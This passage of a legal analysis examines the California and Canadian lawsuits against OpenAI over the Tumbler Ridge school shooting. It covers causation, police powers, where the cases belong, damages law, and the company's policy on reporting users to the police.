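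OpenAI will probably cite *Saelzer v. Advanced Group 400* (2001). Men attacked Marianne Saelzer as she delivered a package to an apartment complex. The owners knew about crime there and had not kept the gates in repair, and her expert said better security would have prevented the attack. The California Supreme Court rejected her claim because nobody knew who the attackers were or how they got in, which made the expert's opinion guesswork. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs at least know who the attacker was, and police files should show how officers had dealt with her before.

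The plaintiffs can cite *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that a lifeguard would not have saved them, because the lack of a lifeguard was the reason there was no witness. Similarly, nobody knows what the RCMP would have done, partly because OpenAI did not alert them. But later courts have kept this exception to the usual rule that plaintiffs must prove causation narrow, and relying on it in 37 cases would be risky.

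The shooter's decision to kill does not automatically excuse OpenAI. A careless defendant is still liable for harm caused by another person's crime if the crime was foreseeable, especially if it was the danger the defendant should have guarded against. *Landeros v. Flood* (1976) is the closest example, because it also involved a failure to report. A doctor in San Jose treated a baby's broken leg without recognising that someone had beaten her, and the baby went home and was beaten again. The California Supreme Court held that the doctor could be liable for the later injuries if a jury found them foreseeable.

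In that case, a doctor at another hospital eventually recognised the abuse and reported it, and the authorities took the baby into protective custody. That made it fairly easy to see what an earlier report would have achieved. No one reported the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats before the attack, so the plaintiffs must work out what would have happened at each step after a call to the police.

### Getting a report to the right officers

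OpenAI had no direct contact with the Canadian police in June 2025. Even after the shooting, it asked the provincial government for an RCMP contact. According to CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026), police documents supporting search warrants state that the FBI told investigators on 15 February that OpenAI had found two accounts. A referral in 2025 might also have gone through the FBI, but a few days' delay would have made little difference because the attack was eight months away.

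A greater risk was that somebody would mishandle the report. In January 2018 a caller warned the FBI's tip line that Nikolas Cruz had guns, wanted to kill people and might attack a school. The FBI did not pass the warning to its Miami office, and less than six weeks later Cruz murdered 17 people at his former school in Parkland, Florida. The US government later agreed to pay survivors and victims' families $127.5 million without admitting fault.

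If the report had reached the RCMP, officers would have had to identify the user. OpenAI says it found the second account after police released the shooter's name, which suggests that its records linked the account to her. If the first account had given police only an IP address, they would probably have needed a court's permission to get the customer's name from the internet provider, under the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *R. v. Spencer* (2014). The rule has an exception for emergencies, but a threat with no date might not have qualified.

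The shooter also went by several surnames. On the day of the attack, the different names led police to think at first that there were two gunmen, CFJC Today reported. But Tumbler Ridge is a small town, and the RCMP is its local force as well as Canada's national one. A first name and a location would probably have been enough for police to identify her, because officers there had dealt with her before.

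### What the police already knew

Police had gone to the family's home several times over a number of years because of concerns about the shooter's mental health. They apprehended her more than once for assessment under British Columbia's Mental Health Act, and sometimes took her to hospital. Deputy Commissioner Dwayne McDonald, who commands the RCMP in the province, disclosed this history the day after the attack, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

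McDonald also said that police had seized firearms from the home "a couple of years ago" and that they were returned after a successful court petition. Global News' *Calls for more information on mental health, gun history* (2026) reports that their lawful owner, whom police have not named, requested the return. Police have also not published the dates of the seizure, the return or the last mental health visit. These dates matter because a visit in spring 2025 would have made a report to police that June look far more urgent than a visit several years earlier would have.

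A constable wrote in one of the warrant papers that the shooter "had mental health problems and was fascinated by firearms". In another, an inspector described her as obsessed with guns. Both documents date from after the attack, so they don't show what officers would have known in June 2025. But Q107's *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was ‘obsessed’ with guns* reports that local officers already knew her name.

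The shooter's earlier contact with police is the plaintiffs' best evidence that a call would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's reviewers could not have known that police had taken guns from her home or taken her to hospital. The RCMP knew this but had not seen the chats. An officer with both pieces of information would have had good reason to treat the chats as more than a teenager's fantasies, and local officers had already used the powers they would have needed to intervene.

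The same history also helps OpenAI. Police had intervened repeatedly, but the shooter came home each time and the guns were returned too. CTV News quoted lawyers asking why guns had been returned to a home where police had previously apprehended the teenager. Jerry Steele, a Vancouver defence lawyer, told Global News that courts very rarely return guns, especially in cases involving young people. If a judge approved the return in this case despite that caution, another report about disturbing writing might have led to another visit and no lasting change.

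### What the law would have let officers do

Under British Columbia's Mental Health Act, an officer can take a person to a doctor if the person appears to have a mental disorder and is acting in a way likely to endanger someone. The officer can rely on information from others. A doctor's certificate allows a hospital to hold the patient for up to 48 hours, and a second certificate extends this to a month, which can be renewed. Few patients would stay for eight months, so any lasting benefit would have had to come from treatment and follow-up.

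Canada's firearms laws offered longer-lasting protection. Section 117.04 of the Criminal Code lets police seize a person's weapons, sometimes without a warrant, if they have reasonable grounds to think that the person's possession of them endangers anyone. A judge can then order the weapons forfeited and ban the person from having any for up to five years. Since 2023 the law has also let anyone ask a court for an emergency ban of up to 30 days, which a judge can later replace with a longer one.

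A firearms ban on the shooter would not have stopped her mother, who had a valid licence, from owning guns. But Global News explains that a court can order someone who lives with a banned person to store their guns elsewhere. Police could also have asked for a peace bond, a court order that restricts a person who is likely to commit serious violence. It can include a weapons ban and last a year, so an order made in summer 2025 could still have been in force in February.

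All of these measures require evidence. Violent writing alone might have justified police going to her home to talk to her, but not a search. If the shooter had already announced an attack on West Edmonton Mall in the messages OpenAI could have forwarded, police would have had much stronger grounds. Her history would also have helped, because a judge considers all the circumstances, not only the latest report.

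A criminal charge would have been less certain. Threatening to kill people is a crime in Canada even if the targets never hear of it, but the speaker must intend the words to intimidate or to be taken seriously. It would be a new legal question whether someone who confides in a chatbot intends either. The police could have removed guns without resolving that question.

### The guns used in the attack

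The RCMP does not believe that the shooter's main weapons were among the guns police had returned. In B.C. RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), the force said it had never previously seized the shotgun believed to have been used at the home or the main gun believed to have been used at the school. It did not know where the main school gun had come from. The statement leaves open whether officers had ever seized the second gun found at the school.

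The New York Times, citing the authorities, reported that the shooter took two guns from her home. Both accounts can be right, because a gun can be in a house without the police knowing who brought it there. The warrant papers released in August do little to clear this up. Tumbler RidgeLines' *What information was released?* reports that nearly all references to the firearms are redacted, though the papers mention a shotgun and a pellet gun at the home.

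If the shotgun and the gun used at the school were already in the house in June 2025, a search could have found them. Q107 reports that police found unsecured firearms there after the attack, and improper storage is itself a ground for seizure. But if the shooter obtained the gun used at the school in the autumn, officers visiting in June could not have taken it. A weapons ban might still have made it harder for her to get, unless she got it illegally.

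A check of official records would not have told officers which guns, if any, were in the house. The mother had no guns registered to her, but Canada doesn't require owners to register ordinary rifles and shotguns. McDonald believed the shooter's own licence had expired in 2024. Castanet explains that a minor's licence lets people aged 12 to 17 borrow these guns for purposes such as hunting and target practice. To find out what was in the house, officers would have had to ask the family or search it.

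### Whether the effect would have lasted until February

In June 2025 the shooter may not yet have been planning to attack the school. The evidence comes from the US case against James Bryant, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring with her. Bryant was in frequent contact with the shooter for the six months before the attack, according to KIRO 7's *Bellingham man charged with conspiring to commit murder* (2026). In an August 2025 conversation quoted in the FBI's complaint, the shooter told Bryant that she wanted to commit the deadliest mass shooting in Canadian history. The shooter said that she preferred a mall and did not want to attack a school, though she saw reasons to (Holliday, *‘I shot them’*, 2026).

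If the shooter was still choosing a target in August, police in June might have found violent fantasies but no plan, which would have made an arrest or a long hospital stay harder to justify. But a weapons ban would not have required a known target, and an early intervention could have reached her before her friendship with Bryant deepened. Even if plaintiffs struggle to show that anyone could have identified the victims, that difficulty does not affect this argument, because removing a gun protects any potential victim.

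A case from Georgia shows how an early police visit can fail to prevent an attack. In May 2023 the FBI received tips about threats on the messaging platform Discord to shoot up an unidentified school. It traced them to Georgia within a day and alerted a county sheriff's office, whose deputies interviewed a 13-year-old boy and his father. The boy denied making the threats. His father said there were hunting guns in the house but his son couldn't use them unsupervised, and the deputies found no grounds for an arrest. Sixteen months later, prosecutors say, the boy killed four people at Apalachee High School with a rifle his father had given him after the visit.

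In that case the report reached the right officers, who found the boy and spoke to him, and the failure came afterwards. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had a longer known history with the police, which might have made officers more persistent, but the similarity between the cases is still a problem for the plaintiffs.

A call to the police could have been unlikely to prevent the attack even if each step required to prevent it was likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a jury gave each of five steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded: the report reaching the right officers, identifying the user, taking the threat seriously, having legal grounds to act, and keeping her from attacking for eight months. The chance of all five would be only about 33 percent. To get above half, each step would need a chance of about 87 percent. The plaintiffs can argue that the first two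 were close to certain in such a small town, but it would still be hard to justify 87 percent for the last.

If OpenAI had learned of the second account in the autumn, the plaintiffs could more easily argue that a call to the police would have prevented the attack. The call would have come closer to the attack, when the shooter's plans may have been more definite. But OpenAI says it did not know about that account until after the shooting, so this argument relies on a weaker claim about what the company knew.

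### Research on averted attacks

The best-known evidence that reports save lives is the US Secret Service's *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021), which examined 67 plots against American schools that were foiled between 2006 and 2018. Most were discovered because the plotters had talked or written about their intentions, and other students often raised the alarm. The study concluded that communities can prevent such attacks if they recognise the warning signs and intervene.

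The study is good evidence for the plaintiffs that reporting a would-be school shooter can prevent an attack. It can't show how often reports work, because it included only plots that failed. It had no comparison group of tips that police dismissed or followed up without preventing an attack. Such a group would include the calls about Parkland and Apalachee, as well as a very large number of reports about people who were never going to hurt anyone. For those people, a year without violence after a police visit doesn't show that the visit prevented an attack.

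*Protecting America's Schools* (2019), an earlier Secret Service study, covered 41 attacks that were carried out. All the attackers had behaved in worrying ways beforehand, and most had communicated their intentions. Similar warning signs therefore preceded both completed attacks and failed plots. Because the cases in the two studies were not matched, comparing them doesn't establish how likely a particular report would have been to prevent an attack.

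Research on removing guns has a similar limitation. *Extreme Risk Protection Orders Intended to Prevent Mass Shootings* (Wintemute et al., 2019) describes 21 Californian cases in which judges ordered people to give up their guns amid fears of a mass shooting. The researchers found no sign that any of these people later carried one out, but acknowledged that nobody could know whether any would have done so without the order.

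An expert witness could use these studies to explain why a referral might have helped, but not to give a reliable probability that it would have. Police records about this household would be more persuasive. If officers had acted firmly on every earlier warning, a jury could reasonably infer that they would have acted on this one. If they had not been following up on concerns, a jury could just as reasonably infer that they would not have acted.

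On the evidence published so far, I would expect the plaintiffs' causation argument to survive a motion to dismiss. At trial it looks close.

A referral would probably have led police to visit the shooter's home, and she might well have lost her access to guns as a result. The RCMP has not released the dates and gun traces needed to determine whether she would still have been without guns in February.

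### Other people who could have raised the alarm

OpenAI was not the only one with information about the shooter. Prosecutors allege that Bryant advised her on where to carry out the attack and sent her money (Owen, 2026, *Alleged Tumbler Ridge mass shooting conspirator set to enter plea*). The FBI says he could have alerted police but encouraged the murders and watched video from the shooter during the attack (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. man charged for conspiring with Tumbler Ridge killer*). These allegations have not been proved in court.

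Ali reports in *Bellingham resident charged, accused of offering help to B.C. Tumbler Ridge shooter* that, according to an FBI official, Bryant admitted she might have been the only person who could have stopped the attack. OpenAI's lawyers would no doubt want to quote that remark, but Bryant had no way of knowing what the RCMP would have done with a report from OpenAI in June 2025.

Discord, which the two used to stay in touch, reported their conversations to the authorities shortly after the attack, Holliday wrote. The gaming platform Roblox said on 12 February that it had removed the shooter's account, which she had used to create a simulation of a shopping mall massacre, CKOM reported. It is unclear whether staff at either company had noticed her earlier.

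An injury can have several legal causes, so other people's failures do not excuse OpenAI if its own failure was a substantial factor. But if OpenAI was only careless, a jury could reduce what it pays by assigning Bryant a share of the blame.

Bryant's alleged role is a bigger problem for the claims about ChatGPT's design. Those claims don't depend on what the police would have done, but the plaintiffs must show that ChatGPT's replies contributed to the attack. OpenAI can now point to a human friend who allegedly offered encouragement, advice and money. The plaintiffs can answer that Bryant and ChatGPT both influenced the shooter, and the logs may show whether she adopted any of ChatGPT's suggestions. Her violent thoughts evidently began before her six months of frequent contact with Bryant, since OpenAI had already banned her first account by then.

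### The police investigation and the inquest

In May 2026 Nina Krieger, the province's public safety minister, said the police investigation was in its final stages (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general to provide update on legal options*, 2026). But on 23 September RCMP Commissioner Mike Duheme wrote that the investigation was still active and that he could not predict when it would end (Bronskill, *RCMP boss Duheme says it’s still too soon to release details*, 2026). Prosecutors charged Bryant two weeks later.

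When police sought a court order for the shooter's ChatGPT records in March, a constable wrote that, to his knowledge, OpenAI was not under investigation for the killings. A judge gave the company 14 days to hand over the records, CFJC Today reported, so the RCMP should by now have had months to compare the chats with its own files.

On 3 March, British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, ordered an inquest into all nine deaths, including the shooter's. BC Coroners Service's *Chief coroner's statement on Tumbler Ridge* (2026) says a jury of five to seven people will hear evidence in public and recommend ways to prevent similar deaths. Depner's *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge* (2026) says the inquest will examine how the mental health and public safety systems work together and how the shooter obtained her guns. It will also consider the role of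 AI, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*.

The coroner's office said it would announce the timing once its own investigation was over. 102.3 The Wave reported that formal proceedings were unlikely before the RCMP finished. The opposition B.C. Conservatives have called for a separate public inquiry, which the provincial government would have to order.

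Duheme has promised that the RCMP will take part fully in the inquest, where its officers could explain under oath why the guns were returned and what they would have done with a warning from OpenAI. The plaintiffs in San Francisco need the same testimony, but an American subpoena cannot compel police officers in British Columbia to give it. The inquest will not resolve the lawsuits, because a coroner's jury cannot decide who is legally responsible.

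## Whether the cases belong in California or British Columbia

OpenAI argues that the families should sue in British Columbia instead, partly because it would be difficult to get testimony from the RCMP for a trial in San Francisco. The plaintiffs have good reason to resist, because many would probably recover much less money in British Columbia, and the parents of the dead children might recover very little.

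### The mediation

On 3 September 2026, the day after the thirty new suits, Premier David Eby said OpenAI had walked away from mediation. He blamed the new suits on that decision, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). He urged Altman "to be good to his word" so that the plaintiffs would not have to relive the attack in court.

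OpenAI did not immediately respond to the news agency. Jason Kwon had said that week that the company would "continue to engage in good faith" with the litigation, but that statement doesn't show whether it had left any talks. Eby was hardly neutral, since he said in the same remarks that the province intended to join the litigation. But a mediation would explain why the plaintiffs' lawyers did not file more suits until September, after promising in April to file them within weeks. A mediation is harder to reconcile with Jay Edelson's statement that his clients are not seeking out-of-court settlements, unless he meant that they had stopped seeking them.

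The public may never learn what each side offered, because California law keeps nearly everything said in a mediation confidential. Neither side can normally use what was said as evidence.

### The September motions

On 2 September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the seven April suits, arguing that British Columbia was the better place for them. Bond reported that it did so after the thirty new complaints arrived that day, but a motion like this takes weeks to prepare, so it was probably not a reaction to the new complaints. *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026) reported a further request on 17 September, and by the next day there were dozens of motions. OpenAI had presumably made the same request in each of the September suits.

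The plaintiffs have filed briefs opposing the motions, and Judge Corley ordered them to make those briefs public on 8 December, Bot Mutiny reported. She had not announced a decision by then on where the cases belong. The only hearing date reported so far is 11 February 2027, for OpenAI's separate motion arguing that it had no duty to warn.

Corley could grant the September motions without deciding the question of duty. In *Sinochem v. Malaysia International Shipping* (2007), the US Supreme Court let a trial judge dismiss a case in favor of a foreign court without first deciding whether the trial court had jurisdiction. The plaintiffs could appeal at once if Corley dismissed the suits in favor of British Columbia, but OpenAI would normally have to wait until the end of the case to appeal if she kept them.

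### When an American judge sends a case abroad

OpenAI relies on forum non conveniens, a doctrine that lets a court decline a case that another country's courts are better placed to hear. A federal judge cannot transfer a case to Canada, so if she accepts OpenAI's argument, she would dismiss the case and the plaintiffs would have to start again there.

The defendant must first show that an adequate court exists elsewhere. The judge then weighs two groups of factors that the Supreme Court set out in *Gulf Oil v. Gilbert* (1947). The private factors are practical ones, including access to documents, the cost of bringing witnesses, and the power to compel unwilling ones to attend. The public factors include each place's interest in the dispute, the law that will govern it, how busy the courts are, and whether it is fair to ask local people to serve as jurors. The balance must clearly favour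 the other country, because a plaintiff normally gets to choose the court.

That choice counts for less when the plaintiff is foreign. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), a small plane crashed in Scotland, killing six Scots. Gaynell Reyno, who represented the passengers' estates, sued the American makers of the plane and its propeller in the United States, and admitted she did so because American law was more favourable. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal. It reasoned that people who sue at home have probably chosen a convenient court, whereas foreigners who sue in America may have chosen it for other reasons. It also held that less favourable law abroad should carry little weight unless the remedy there is so poor that it amounts to none.

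*Piper* is a serious problem for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs. They come from Canada, and their lawyers have said publicly that damages are higher in California. They also can't plausibly call British Columbia's courts inadequate, because Maya Gebala's family sued there first. According to CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*, that claim accused OpenAI of failing to act on what it knew and of designing ChatGPT in a way that risked making users psychologically dependent on it. Low damages would not make British Columbia's courts inadequate. In *Lueck v. Sundstrand* (2001), the federal appeals court that covers California sent a plane crash case to New Zealand, even though the law there barred the plaintiffs from suing for their injuries and compensated them through a state scheme.

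An adequate court must also have power over the defendant, and OpenAI has been arguing that it should not have to appear in an Ontario court, where Canadian news publishers are suing it for copyright infringement. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case because its companies are based in the United States, according to a summary of the first ruling on the legal site Mondaq. The judge refused, finding that OpenAI had not shown that the United States was clearly the better place for the dispute. Ontario's Court of Appeal rejected the company's appeal in November, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026).

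OpenAI's two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a case about copying articles and a case about a school shooting involve different evidence. But they give Corley a reason to insist that OpenAI formally accept the jurisdiction of British Columbia's courts before she dismisses any of the cases. Judges often attach such conditions. She could also make the company promise not to argue that the plaintiffs sued too late, and to make its staff and documents available in Canada.

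Without conditions like these, a dismissal can end a case in practice. The law professor David Robertson surveyed lawyers whose cases American judges had sent abroad, and reported in 1987 that fewer than 4 percent had gone to trial in the other country. The survey is old, and some of the other cases settled. Families in British Columbia, who already have a Vancouver law firm, would find it much easier to start again than most plaintiffs in that survey.

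### Where the evidence is

According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), OpenAI says that the victims, police officers, mental health providers, school officials and much of the evidence on causation are in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a California subpoena. That is accurate, but it leaves out OpenAI's own people and files.

| Evidence | Where most of it is likely to be | What it would help to prove |
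|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's investigators and executives, the review file, the referral rules | California | Who decided not to call the police, and why |
| Engineers, test results and design records for ChatGPT | California | Whether the product was defective |
| RCMP officers, and police files on the guns and earlier visits | British Columbia | Whether a call would have prevented the attack |
| Doctors and hospitals that treated the shooter | British Columbia | What treatment or detention could have achieved |
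| The plaintiffs, their families and their therapists | British Columbia | How badly the attack harmed them |
| James Bryant and the FBI's evidence against him | Washington state | Who else influenced the shooter |
| Company records at Discord and Roblox | California | What other platforms knew |

The appeals court in California tells judges to consider how important the witnesses are, not just how many there are. The evidence is split fairly evenly by that measure, because a jury would need the Californian witnesses to decide whether OpenAI did wrong and the Canadian witnesses to decide whether any wrongdoing made a difference to what happened.

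Distance matters less than it did in 1981, because both sides can exchange documents electronically and take testimony by video. The plaintiffs have also volunteered to come to San Francisco. Most of them would have to travel far even for a trial in Vancouver, which is more than 1,000 kilometres from Tumbler Ridge by road.

Testimony from unwilling witnesses is harder to get. Corley can ask a court in British Columbia to order someone to testify, and Canadian judges often agree to such requests, but they can refuse or narrow them. The RCMP might well object while its investigation is open. It can be easier to get evidence from the United States for a Canadian case, because a U.S. federal statute lets American judges order people in the country to provide evidence for a foreign lawsuit. This gives OpenAI a good argument for having the cases heard in British Columbia.

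The plaintiffs can answer that they would learn much less about the company under Canadian procedure. In British Columbia, a party suing a corporation can usually question only one of its representatives under oath before trial, for up to seven hours. Under American federal rules, each side can question up to ten witnesses without the judge's permission. Plaintiffs who want to question Lehane, Kwon, Altman and the investigators separately would strongly prefer the American rules.

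*Piper* also supports OpenAI because the manufacturers in that case could not bring the pilot's estate or the plane's owner into the American suit, and the Supreme Court held that this burden was enough to support a dismissal. OpenAI may want to blame the Canadian authorities for returning guns to the shooter's home. American law gives foreign governments immunity from most claims over injuries outside the United States, so OpenAI probably can't bring the RCMP into the San Francisco cases, though it could try to do so in British Columbia. But a California jury can generally assign a share of the blame to someone who is not a party to the case, which would reduce the burden on OpenAI.

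### Whose dispute it is

OpenAI argues in its motion that the suits will overlap with "Canada's ongoing examination of its own institutions and policy choices", whereas California has a "generalized interest" in claims against companies that "happen to be headquartered in the state".

British Columbia has a very strong interest in the cases. Eight people died there, and a trial would examine how its hospitals treated the shooter and how guns came back into her home. Jurors in San Francisco know little about health care or gun control there. The overlap with the coroner's inquest is a weaker argument for holding the trial in British Columbia, because it would exist wherever the trial took place.

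OpenAI understates California's interest in the cases. The plaintiffs say people at the company's San Francisco office made the decisions they are suing over, and jurors there have a reasonable interest in how one of the city's largest technology companies handles threats of violence.

The plaintiffs can cite *Carijano v. Occidental Petroleum* (2011), in which Indigenous people from the Peruvian Amazon sued an oil company in Los Angeles, where it was headquartered, over polluted rivers. The trial judge sent the case to Peru, but the appeals court reversed the decision, holding that California has a significant interest in providing a court for people harmed by its own companies. The case differs from theirs because a Californian environmental group was also a plaintiff, so the judge had to give more weight to the choice of Los Angeles.

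### The provincial suit

British Columbia's own government has since weakened OpenAI's argument by suing in California too. The province said in July that it might sue OpenAI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. may 'use the courts' to sue OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). It had hired lawyers in both Canada and the United States (Law360 Canada, *B.C. eyes lawsuit over Tumbler Ridge shooting*), so it could have sued in either country.

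Most reports date British Columbia's suit to Monday, 21 September 2026. AFP's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026) says the province filed that day. Mall (2026), in *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*, carried a statement from Niki Sharma, then attorney general, within hours. Bot Mutiny gives October, but September is almost certainly right, because several news organisations covered the announcement as it happened.

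Sharma said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province later attached the complete logs to its complaint. However it obtained them, it no longer needs the company's cooperation to read them.

The province accuses OpenAI of negligence and says a warning to the police could have prevented the attack. Its losses differ from the families'. A government in its position can mainly seek to recover public money it spent because of the shooting, such as on hospital care, counselling and the emergency response.

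American courts are often unwilling to award governments the cost of emergency services. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka and Santa Fe Railway* (1983), an Arizona city sought the cost of evacuating residents after railway tank cars carrying gas derailed. The federal appeals court that also covers California refused to make the railway pay, because taxpayers normally bear such costs unless a statute provides otherwise. British Columbia has a statute that lets it recover the cost of treating people injured by a wrongdoer. The province may therefore want the San Francisco court to apply Canadian law to part of its claim, which would support OpenAI's point that the case raises questions of British Columbian law.

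Overall, though, the provincial suit hurts OpenAI's motions. It is awkward for the company to argue that British Columbia's interests require a trial there when the province's elected government has asked for one in San Francisco. The suit also makes some of the missing evidence obtainable, because the province must hand over its relevant records. So must the local school district, which is also suing. A foreign government that sues in an American court can also face related counterclaims there. None of this applies to the RCMP, which polices the province under contract but is a federal force.

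OpenAI can cite a precedent in reply. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, the Indian government sued the American parent company in New York on the victims' behalf, arguing that its own courts could not cope with the litigation. A federal judge sent the case to India anyway, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 1987. A government's preference therefore does not decide where a case is heard, particularly when the government is seeking money for itself.

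The Bhopal courts, however, found that Indians had managed the plant and that nearly all the important evidence was in India. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, made the decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Because of this, and because the province has taken the plaintiffs' side, Corley seems somewhat more likely to keep the cases than to dismiss them. A dismissal would still be defensible under *Piper*, and appeal courts give trial judges a good deal of freedom on this question.

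### What the plaintiffs could recover in British Columbia

Canada has limited damages for pain and suffering since *Andrews v. Grand and Toy* (1978). A traffic accident had left James Andrews, aged 21, almost completely paralysed. The Supreme Court of Canada awarded him the full cost of his future care, but held that no amount of money could make up for his pain and suffering. It capped damages for pain and suffering at C$100,000, partly because it feared that awards would otherwise keep growing and that the public would pay for them.

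The limit rises with inflation. The plaintiffs' Canadian lawyers put it at about C$470,000 in March 2026, or roughly a third of a million US dollars. Courts award the maximum only for the most catastrophic injuries. California has no such limit outside medical malpractice.

The cap would limit some plaintiffs much more than others. Maya Gebala's largest losses may be the cost of her care and her lost future earnings, which Canadian courts compensate in full. The September plaintiffs are mostly claiming for distress, so the cap would apply to the main part of their claims. If all thirty of them and Maya received the maximum, the total for pain and suffering would be about C$14.6 million. In April, Edelson forecast more than US$1 billion.

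The cap may not apply to the plaintiffs. British Columbia's appeal court held in *S.Y. v. F.G.C.* (1996) that it did not apply to a victim of sexual abuse, because the reasons for the cap did not fit that kind of deliberate wrong. The plaintiffs could argue that the cap should not apply to knowingly helping a killer either, but they would first have to prove that OpenAI knowingly helped.

Of the plaintiffs, the families of the dead would fare worst in British Columbia. Under the province's Family Compensation Act, relatives can recover the financial losses that a death causes them, but nothing for grief or the loss of the person's company. A family that relied on a parent's wages therefore has some protection. The parents of a 12-year-old usually didn't depend on the child for financial support, so they may receive little more than funeral expenses. The child's estate can't claim for the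 child's pain or lost future earnings. In California, parents can't recover for grief itself, but they can recover for the loss of a child's love and companionship, which a jury can value in the millions.

Canadian courts also very rarely make large punitive awards. In *Whiten v. Pilot Insurance* (2002), an insurer accused a family of burning down their own house, although its investigators had found no evidence of arson. The Supreme Court of Canada restored a jury's award of C$1 million but said it was higher than the justices would have chosen.

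The C$1.5 million record that the plaintiffs' lawyers cite appears to be right for a claim by one person. In a class action for a very large number of smokers, however, a Quebec judge ordered tobacco companies to pay about C$131 million in punitive damages in 2015. Still, nothing in Canadian practice resembles the "historic" sum that the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs want. California has no fixed limit on punitive damages, although constitutional limits apply.

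The loser of a Canadian civil case usually pays part of the winner's legal costs, while in America each side generally pays its own. A teacher who sued OpenAI in British Columbia and lost could owe the company a substantial sum.

### Which place's law a California judge would apply

Even if the cases stay in San Francisco, the judge could apply British Columbia's law on damages instead of California's. A federal judge hearing claims under state law has to follow that state's rules for choosing between its own law and another place's. In California, the judge takes each disputed issue separately and asks whether the two laws differ and whether both places have an interest in applying their own. If both are true, the judge applies the law of the place whose interest would suffer more if its law were ignored.

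*Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974) strongly supports the plaintiffs on the damages caps. A man from Mexico had died in a car accident in California, and Mexican law would have limited his family's damages to less than US$2,000. The California Supreme Court refused to apply the limit. It reasoned that the limit was meant to protect Mexican defendants, that the case had none, and that Mexico would gain nothing if its own residents received less from a Californian.

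The same reasoning applies fairly well to OpenAI. Canada's cap protects Canadian defendants and the Canadians who pay their insurance premiums, and British Columbia has no obvious interest in saving money for a company in San Francisco. OpenAI can reply that the accident in *Hurtado* happened in California, while the Tumbler Ridge attack happened in Canada. But in *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), the California Supreme Court said that a state ordinarily has the predominant interest in regulating conduct within its borders. If Corley treats OpenAI's June 2025 decision as the relevant conduct, *McCann* would favour California's law on duty and punitive damages too.

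A judge can still choose foreign law when an American company is the defendant. American sailors sued General Electric in California, saying that radiation from the Fukushima nuclear disaster had made them ill. The company had designed the reactors. The sailors succeeded in keeping their case in an American court, but in *Cooper v. Tokyo Electric Power* (2020), the federal appeals court applied a Japanese law that makes only the operator of a nuclear plant liable, so their claim against General Electric failed.

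British Columbia's liability law would help each side in some ways and hurt it in others. Canada's common-law provinces do not hold manufacturers strictly liable for defective designs, so the plaintiffs would lose one of their most promising claims and have to prove that OpenAI was negligent.

Canadian law on protecting people from someone else's crime could be more favorable to the plaintiffs. In *Fullowka v. Pinkerton's* (2010), a striking miner's bomb had killed nine men in a Yellowknife gold mine. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the mine's security company and the government that regulated its safety both owed the men a duty of care. The families lost only because both had taken reasonable care. OpenAI had no comparable connection to the school, but the case shows that a Canadian court would not necessarily reject the claim at the outset.

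British Columbia is also more generous to victims when several people share the blame. A victim who was not at fault can collect the full award from any one of those responsible, who must then try to recover the others' shares from them. In California, a careless defendant owes only its own share of an award for distress. Suppose a court valued a student's distress at C$300,000 and put 20 percent of the blame on OpenAI. The company would owe the student C$60,000 under California's rule and all C$300,000 under British Columbia's. A plaintiff would want California's rule on the size of the award and British Columbia's on who pays it. California's judges choose the law issue by issue, so her lawyers could at least ask for both.

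## When an AI company should report a user to the police

Whichever court hears the cases will be judging a decision OpenAI made under a policy it has since replaced. In her February letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, O'Leary wrote that under the new policy the company "would refer the account banned in June 2025" if it came across the account today. That will make it hard for OpenAI to argue that nobody could reasonably have called the police over the account's messages, but it doesn't prove the old policy was unlawful, because a company can improve its rules without having broken the law before.

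### What OpenAI changed

The wording of the referral threshold has barely changed since June 2025. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), posted on 28 April, still requires "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". But staff now need less evidence, because a user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also seems to have given up some discretion, since its August 2025 summary said it "may" refer an imminent threat to the police and the April post says that it does.

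In the review process described in the April post, software flags an account, and a trained reviewer reads the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on. A small share of cases goes to investigators, who assess the overall risk against written criteria. The post doesn't say who makes the final decision, or whether an executive can overrule an investigator who wants to call the police. The September plaintiffs allege that an executive did so.

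It is unclear when the looser criteria took effect. O'Leary wrote in February that OpenAI had brought in outside experts "several months ago" to refine them, which suggests that at least some of the change came before the shooting. OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked for the date. If it loosened its criteria in autumn 2025, it had a reason to look again at people it had already banned for violent content, including the shooter. A jury could probably also hear about a change made before the shooting.

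After talking to Altman, Solomon said OpenAI had agreed to review previously flagged cases and report to the RCMP any that met the new standard. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the conversation but did not specifically confirm that the new standard would apply to old cases.

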